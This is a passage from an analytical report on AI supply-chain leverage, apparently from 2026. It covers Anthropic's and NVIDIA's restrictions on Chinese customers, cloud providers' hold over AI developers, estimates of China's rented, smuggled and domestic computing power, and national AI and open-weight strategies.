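The same month, Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned companies because of their ownership. It already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could use its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported country. The change took effect immediately and also applied to owners from Russia, Iran and North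 Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that customers would use Claude's answers to train competing models, a technique called distillation. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the restriction the first of its kind by a US AI company. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would reduce revenue by low hundreds of millions of dollars.

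No US rule required Anthropic's restriction. BIS issued its Affiliates Rule more than three weeks later, and it covers only companies whose owners are on US trade restriction lists, while Anthropic's restriction covers subsidiaries of any company headquartered in China. Anthropic was also campaigning for stricter export controls, so it shared the government's aim but went further.

Anthropic's ban is a form of denial, because a Singapore company with a Chinese parent can regain access only by changing its owners, not by changing how it uses Claude. But the company can use another model. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed supplying the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* (The Free Press Journal) reports that some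 Chinese companies, including Ant Financial, kept using Claude through indirect routes, and that Anthropic tightened its enforcement in response.

### NVIDIA's limit on data centre operators

In the summer of 2026, NVIDIA's sales staff began telling foreign cloud providers that they could get new contracts only if at least 51 per cent of their revenue came from outside China. The Financial Times revealed the policy in November, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. The policy applies worldwide but not to existing contracts. NVIDIA does not appear to have put it in writing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* reported that the company neither confirmed nor denied the policy to the news agency AFP.

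This was leverage over the operators, who could keep buying chips if they changed their mix of customers, but it denied chips to the Chinese companies that rented from them.

The reports differ on whether the limit applies to revenue, services or chips, which could determine whether an operator complies. If an operator rented 40 per cent of its chips to Chinese companies, and they paid 60 per cent more per chip than its other customers, it would pass a test based on chips but fail one based on revenue, because about 52 per cent of its income would come from China. Chinese customers may well pay more, since a rack of NVIDIA's B300 chips cost about $2.8 million in China in October and $600,000 elsewhere, according to TechRadar.

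NVIDIA has not explained why it set the limit at roughly half. BIS says its 2023 rule already had a 50 per cent threshold, so NVIDIA may have been protecting itself from prosecution. Commercial motives are a poor explanation, because NVIDIA says publicly that clouds built on American chips should win business everywhere.

Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* reports that after BIS announced its remote-access rule on 16 November, companies that sell NVIDIA's chips told neoclouds to stop serving Chinese firms if they wanted to keep buying. Under a limit based on chips, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. BIS now requires a licence to rent them more than about 758. The sellers' demand is stricter than the law because it rules out even rentals that need no licence. Crosignani and colleagues found that some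 American suppliers were similarly cautious and dropped Chinese customers the export controls did not cover.

Operators that want to expand have little bargaining power, because this year NVIDIA has more than halved the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips. A Singapore cloud provider told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough international customers outside the United States. Enforcing the rule also hurts the sellers, which are looking for new buyers for chips they had meant for data centres with Chinese tenants.

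### Cloud providers' hold over AI developers

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic control access to their models but depend on cloud companies for computing power to train and run them. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested in the developers in return for equity and some rights to a share of revenue. They also had certain rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

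Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer that must spend $3 billion of it in the investor's data centres. The developer can spend only $1 billion as it likes, and it relies on one company for both money and computing power. If their relationship breaks down, the developer could lose further funding and its capacity to train models at the same time. The Commission's staff warned that contracts and technical differences could make it expensive to switch providers. For example, a developer that has written its software for Amazon's chips must adapt it to run on Google's.

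The staff also warned that cloud partners could gain access to sensitive technical and business information. A partner that learns of a weakness in a model could use that knowledge in a dispute or take it to the government. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised concerns about Fable 5 with the White House in June 2026, but it is unclear whether he learned of them through Amazon's partnership with Anthropic.

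The study examined what such contracts allow and how they might affect competition, so it is not evidence that a provider has forced a developer to do something. A provider that has invested in a developer also has a reason not to coerce it. In October 2025, Microsoft valued its roughly 27 per cent stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion. A cut-off that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would have lost Microsoft $13.5 billion. The stake works like one of Williamson's hostages, because it makes Microsoft's promise to keep supplying OpenAI easier to believe.

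Developers have since spread their business among more suppliers. Within days of the study, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and kept only a right of first refusal. It gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon the next week. That autumn, Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of Google's AI chips and committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, while keeping Amazon as a main supplier.

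Anthropic also has more ways to reach customers and raise money than it did in early 2025. It now offers Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and investment firms led a $65 billion funding round that valued it at $965 billion. A cloud company that threatened to withdraw its investment would therefore have less influence over Anthropic.

Computing power is harder to replace than money. A developer that loses a large supplier needs another with thousands of idle chips, and it may still owe payments under the old contract. But a provider that has built data centres for one developer needs that developer to keep paying. Large, long-term contracts therefore make it risky for either side to withdraw. They give no protection against the US government, which has authority over all these suppliers.

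### What restrains a supplier

The Nayara case suggests that a pending court case can make a company hesitate even before a ruling. Nayara had a contract, access to a court in its own country, and a supplier that wanted to keep doing business there. A customer whose contract sends disputes to a foreign court, or lets the supplier suspend services whenever sanctions apply, would have a weaker case.

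Microsoft has tried to reassure European governments with stronger contracts. Milward told the British MPs that the company had promised to defend its government customers in US courts. This makes an unlawful order easier to challenge, but Microsoft would still have to obey a lawful one. After the Khan affair, Microsoft's lawyers reportedly concluded that the company only provides a platform and that customers should decide which employees may use it. That approach could work for sanctions on one official, but it would not have helped when the United States sanctioned the entire court. Without the cloud licence, Microsoft would have had to stop serving the court.

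Reputation restrains a company's own decisions more than its response to its government. At the UK Parliament hearing, the MP Charlie Maynard told Milward that the US government could put much more pressure on Microsoft than anyone else could. Milward replied that a company that chose to cut off its customers would soon go out of business. Reputation can also push a company to cut off a customer. In the Israeli case, Microsoft faced months of dissent from employees as well as outside criticism, according to the digital rights group EFF. EFF also notes reports that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business later left.

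In April 2025, Microsoft offered to keep a copy of its source code in a secure vault in Switzerland. NL Times reported that one Dutch critic asked how this would help him as a customer. The code might let engineers maintain the software after a break with Microsoft, but customers would also need servers and people who know how to run the service. Milward mentioned two other safeguards. Customers can encrypt their data with their own keys, which keeps it secret but does not keep a service running. They can also use Azure Local, a version of the cloud that can run some kinds of work for a time without a connection to Microsoft.

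How easily a customer can leave a provider depends on what it has to move. Khan needed only a new email address. Nayara quickly found temporary email but could not retrieve the data locked in its Microsoft account. The Israeli unit had weeks of warning and reportedly used them to move its recordings. Chinese companies that Anthropic excludes can switch to OpenAI or Google for as long as those companies accept them. A neocloud has a harder choice because it needs NVIDIA's permission to buy more chips, and the customers it would have to give up may be the ones paying for the chips it already has.

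## Measurements of dependence and substitution

A customer's dependence on a supplier is the gap between the value of access and the value of the best substitute (V − S in the compliance condition). Nobody can observe this gap directly, so researchers have instead counted AI chips by location, data center operator and seller, along with the chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle.

### Countries with and without AI chips

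In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins checked the websites and customer menus of six large cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Their paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, reports which of five NVIDIA chips customers could rent in each cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres near a named city). They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips.

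The researchers then sorted countries by the best chip on offer. They counted Hong Kong separately from mainland China.

| Group | Best chip for rent | Number of countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100 | 17 | United States, China, Japan, France, India |
| Compute South | V100 (2017) | 13 | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All the rest | United Arab Emirates, Poland, Spain |

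A state's group indicates what its government could regulate on its own territory. A state in the Compute North could require developers to have a model audited before they train it there. A state in the Compute South would mostly be limited to deciding which finished models run locally, and one in the Compute Desert could do neither.

China had 27 cloud regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, but most of China's offered only the old V100. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. The census did not count chips, so it treated a region with a few hundred the same as one with tens of thousands. None of the ten experts interviewed could or would give quantities. The census also left out Google's own AI chips and private clusters, although Meta alone was then investing in about 340,000 NVIDIA chips for its own use.

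The map also went out of date quickly. Malaysia had a single region with V100s in 2023, but by 2026 it was the main place where Chinese companies rented advanced chips. Much of that capacity belongs to operators outside the six companies in the census. A later version covers nine providers and more types of chip. It found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which could train models, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Some of the increase comes from the wider coverage.

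### Who runs the buildings

A data centre's location does not show who operates it. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. The projects were worth $360 billion in total. The table shows which companies operated them.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
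|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including projects in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these included many of the largest. An outside estimate puts 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity inside the United States. If American companies also operate 48 per cent of the rest, the US government has some legal claim over:

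0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

This is 76 per cent of the world total. If every unknown operator were American, the share would be about 93 per cent. It could also be lower than 76 per cent, because China publishes little about its data centres. The researchers began by searching for "sovereign compute projects" in each country, so they may have missed ordinary commercial clusters. They also used investment as a proxy for computing power, but how much a given investment buys varies with the price of land, labour and chips.

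A country that hosts data centres may control little of them, as the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore, shows. Three sites there hold about 94 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks at overseas data centres linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. DayOne, which runs the two largest, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance. Bridge Data Centres, which the investment firm Bain Capital backs, runs the third. Malaysia provides the land and electricity, but the main customers are Chinese and the US government licenses the chips.

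After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The permit requirement is good evidence of leverage because Malaysia introduced it after a threat and before any cut-off. The fall in imports is weaker evidence that smuggling stopped, since smugglers may have moved to other countries.

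### American and Chinese shares of computing power

In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent (Tao, *China's AI compute centers*, 2025). Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share at about 90 per cent in 2026.

Those figures imply that the United States has roughly five times as much as China. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, says 16 times. The Russian technology site ServerNews says the higher figure refers to computing power for training. The two ratios come from different years and may cover different chips, so they do not show that the gap has tripled.

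The gap in production is much wider. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China each year, according to 80,000 Hours. China therefore has far more computing power than its own factories could supply, and it gets the rest by importing, smuggling and renting American chips. Only two of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026), an article in the Mexican business magazine Expansión.

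China's total AI compute is uncertain. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have*, one researcher added up chips from every known source and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague worked backwards from the models that Chinese companies train and run and got nearly the same number, but admitted to a good deal of "vibes-based guessing". They were confident only of the order of magnitude.

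### NVIDIA's share of Chinese sales

NVIDIA had about 95 per cent of China's advanced chip market before the United States tightened its controls. The investment bank Bernstein estimated NVIDIA's share at 66 per cent in 2024 and 40 per cent in 2025, and forecast 8 per cent for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese designs to take nearly 90 per cent of sales in 2026.

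In a June 2026 survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, Chinese technology executives said they spent 30 per cent of their AI chip budgets on local products and expected to spend 46 per cent over the next year, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*.

Sales figures can exaggerate substitution because they usually count chips, and Chinese chips are slower. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that it takes roughly three to five of Huawei's Ascend chips to match one NVIDIA Blackwell. If the ratio is four to one, a market with equal numbers of each chip would get 80 per cent of its computing power from NVIDIA. Huawei's chips are more competitive for running trained models, because memory speed often matters more there than arithmetic speed.

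A country can also become more self-sufficient in chips by using fewer of them. Morgan Stanley expects China's self-sufficiency in AI chips to rise from 42 per cent in 2025 to 70 per cent by 2030. A country that makes 42 chips and imports 58 could achieve the same rise without making any more, by cutting its imports to 18 (42 of 60 is 70 per cent). Some of NVIDIA's fall in 2026 reflects such a cut in imports, since Beijing turned away most of the H200s that Washington had approved.

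NVIDIA's sales in China also exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, forecast that American designs would still provide about 65 per cent of China's computing power at the end of 2027. Estimates of American leverage depend heavily on which share is used. Under the formula used earlier for dominant suppliers, losing a source with 95 per cent of the market multiplies the cost of computing by about 4.5, compared with 1.7 for a source with 65 per cent and 1.04 for one with 8 per cent.

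### How many chips Huawei can make

The formula probably understates the cost to China, because Huawei cannot easily expand. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate of 1 to 2 per cent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* made deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories and still estimated only 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027. Huawei's output would grow but fall relative to NVIDIA's, because NVIDIA is growing faster.

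SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about China's capacity and argues that SMIC could make several million Ascend dies. A die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, needs high-bandwidth memory beside it to work as an AI chip, and Chinese companies cannot make enough of this memory. Because of manufacturing problems, CXMT, China's main producer, can use only a fifth of its output of one recent generation, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. SemiAnalysis' estimate for dies and Epoch AI's for finished chips may therefore both be right. Epoch AI expects that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone.

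### Chips rented abroad

The INF Tech and Tencent rentals total 17,300 chips, equivalent to about 39,000 H100s if all of them are B200s. That is about 4 per cent of the one million H100 equivalents that the IFP estimated Chinese companies were renting in 2026.

ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November 2026, after US officials expressed concern. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision.

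Estimates of how much of China's computing power is rented depend on the estimation method. ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third in April 2026 and, with a new method, at about a fifth in November. Rented chips are more important than their overall share suggests, because they tend to be in large clusters. Among clusters big enough to train the most advanced AI models, rentals make up about a third.

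Many of these rentals are hard to end early. Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity in south-east Asia under contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A customer might still owe rent on chips it could no longer use.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations provide evidence for a number of chips close to the low end. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody can measure well.

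The IFP put smuggled chips at about a fifth of China's supply by late 2026. It estimated the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, which implies about 920,000 were smuggled. If both estimates are right, the number of smuggled chips rose but their share fell, because China's supply of other chips grew faster.

### How the forecast for 2027 adds up

The IFP forecast that China's computing power would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The total counts Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rentals. The IFP expected rentals to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, or 32 per cent of the total, and smuggled chips to supply another 7 per cent.

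The table's figures for the other sources come from the institute's estimate that 65 per cent of the total would be American designs. They depend on the assumption that all the rented and smuggled chips are American.

| Source | H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 2.8 million | 32% |
| Smuggled | 0.6 million | 7% |
| Other American designs, mostly legal imports | 2.3 million | 26% |
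| Chinese and other designs | 3.1 million | 35% |

The forecast of 0.6 million smuggled chips is lower than the 920,000 that the institute's current share implies. If both figures counted the same chips, some smuggled chips would have to disappear. The forecast may count only recent smuggling, or leave out older chips. According to Expansión, the institute had assumed in earlier work that smugglers would take 4 per cent of the AI chips that American companies planned to produce in 2026, or 276,000. A small change in that percentage would move the forecast by tens of thousands of chips.

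The forecast predates the November 2026 rule on remote access. If that rule ended all the rentals and nothing replaced them, China would have 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million, which is still more than it had in 2026. In ChinaTalk's model, for every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops, Chinese companies would reach a given level of training capacity a little over a month later by the end of 2028. Half the spread in the model's results comes from uncertainty about how much the rule will stop.

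### What switching costs Chinese developers

Product delays may measure dependence better than any chip count. The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026. One source told Reuters that new US restrictions on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*). A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

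Larger Chinese companies have more alternatives to overseas data centres. Alibaba plans to train more of its Qwen models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiles of NVIDIA chips, and both are among the first in line for the best Chinese chips. Cutting off access to overseas data centres could therefore give Washington much more leverage over Moonshot than over Alibaba, even though both rely heavily on them.

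These reports are only weeks old and come mostly from unnamed sources. Developers also miss release dates for ordinary reasons. American companies have also been trying to stop Chinese developers from training models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects those efforts to affect some Chinese developers sooner than the loss of rented chips will.

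### Whether controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of export controls argue that they push China to build an industry that will later compete with NVIDIA. Supporters reply that China intended to build one anyway.

China published a national AI development plan in 2017, before the United States restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes state support for everything from chips to applications, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. But Chan told a congressional committee that the 2017 plan is geared towards using AI in fields such as manufacturing and health care. The plan shows an ambition to lead in AI, which China could have pursued with NVIDIA's chips.

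Controls also appear to have changed priorities. American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that competition over AI and the need to replace NVIDIA, AMD and Intel increasingly drive China's development of chipmaking equipment. Clayton and colleagues found that companies facing export controls elsewhere have also tended to spend more on research.

The timing of NVIDIA's decline fits neither account neatly. The company still had two-thirds of the Chinese market in 2024, two years after the first controls. Its share collapsed in 2025 and 2026, when Washington briefly restricted the H20 and Beijing told its companies to buy Chinese chips. Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks Jensen Huang alerted Beijing to the danger of relying on foreign technology when he argued for selling to China. If he is right, offering chips can encourage substitution, as banning them can.

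Much of the disagreement comes from treating all the controls as one policy. A ban on selling AI chips gives Huawei more customers, but bans on selling chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips it can make for them. The Council on Foreign Relations says the equipment controls have made it hard for SMIC to move beyond its current manufacturing process. Without those controls, China might have a much better substitute for the banned chips today.

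Chan attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese start-ups to limited capital as well as export controls. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have fewer chips than their American rivals even without export controls.

### National AI programmes

Governments outside the United States and China have announced large budgets for AI. The table lists three of the biggest programmes, with figures collected by Woodward and Rogoyski.

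| Programme | Money | Planned capacity | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | A 5-gigawatt campus | American chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion planned | 2.2 gigawatts of data centres | American technology and export rules |
| European Union | A target of €200 billion in public and private investment | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips and expensive electricity |

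Most of this capacity, including most of the Emirati campus, does not exist yet. If the European Union completes all five sites, they will have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the 550,000 already at one American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Europe's LUMI supercomputer in Finland has been running for several years with 11,912 AMD chips. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or similar problems for a quarter of the French and Dutch projects in their data and 12 per cent of projects worldwide.

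New data centres may also leave a country as dependent as before. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found that about 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one. It concluded that governments trying to avoid American cloud companies mostly end up relying on another part of the American industry, such as its chipmakers.

Training a leading model is harder still, because the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Meanwhile, roughly every eight months, better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. At these rates, if a leading model costs $100 million to train today, a government could match it in two years for about $12.5 million, but the leading model of that time would cost more than $1.2 billion.

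Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states aim to run models rather than train the best ones. They estimate that data centres for sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

### Open-weight models as a hedge

That strategy relies on somebody else publishing good models, as Chinese companies do for now. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

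Users still need chips to run a downloaded model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would alone fill the memory of 35 H100s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* points out that almost all the cloud chips that can run it come from American companies. An open model therefore protects a country much better against losing API access than against losing chips.

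Access to the next generation of open models is less certain. Chinese developers improve their models partly by distilling American ones. The IFP estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap between Chinese and American models and helps as much as having four times as many chips. If American companies stop distillation, or China restricts exports of its best models, users abroad will have to use older models.

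The US government may also restrict which models American companies and allies can use. In July 2026, 179 start-up founders and companies wrote to the government to protest limits it was reportedly considering on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others defended open models in a joint statement two days later. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, along with the hardware to run them.

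The United States has tried to control freely copied software before. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source code, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. However, encryption runs on any ordinary computer, so the government had no specialized hardware to control, as it does with AI chips.

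### European purchasing and the Galileo precedent

Europe's reaction to the June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models is clearer in speeches and draft rules than in sales figures. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership as the work becomes more sensitive. Tech Policy Press says the act aims to restrict foreign cloud providers from sensitive work. But 25 chief executives of European cloud companies had already called in March for the act to include tests of ownership and control, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). Their companies would gain business from the tests, so their support is weak evidence of what customers want.

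Europe built Galileo because the United States could cut off GPS, and it is the usual precedent for allies duplicating an American system. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou for similar reasons, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances are even less credible for AI, because private companies own the models and have duties to their shareholders and creditors as well as their government.

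Whether a substitute is worth building also depends on how often it needs replacing. In the earlier example, a good substitute cost the target 10 and gained it 3.2 per demand, so the target recovered its cost by the fourth demand. If the target had to spend 10 again before each demand, as it might with AI models that soon go out of date, it would lose 6.8 each time.

A cheaper substitute can still be worthwhile. If an older open-weight model raised S from 4 to 6, the target would gain 1.6 per demand, so keeping the model up to date would make sense as long as it cost less than that. This may be why most governments adapt open models instead of trying to match the leading American ones.
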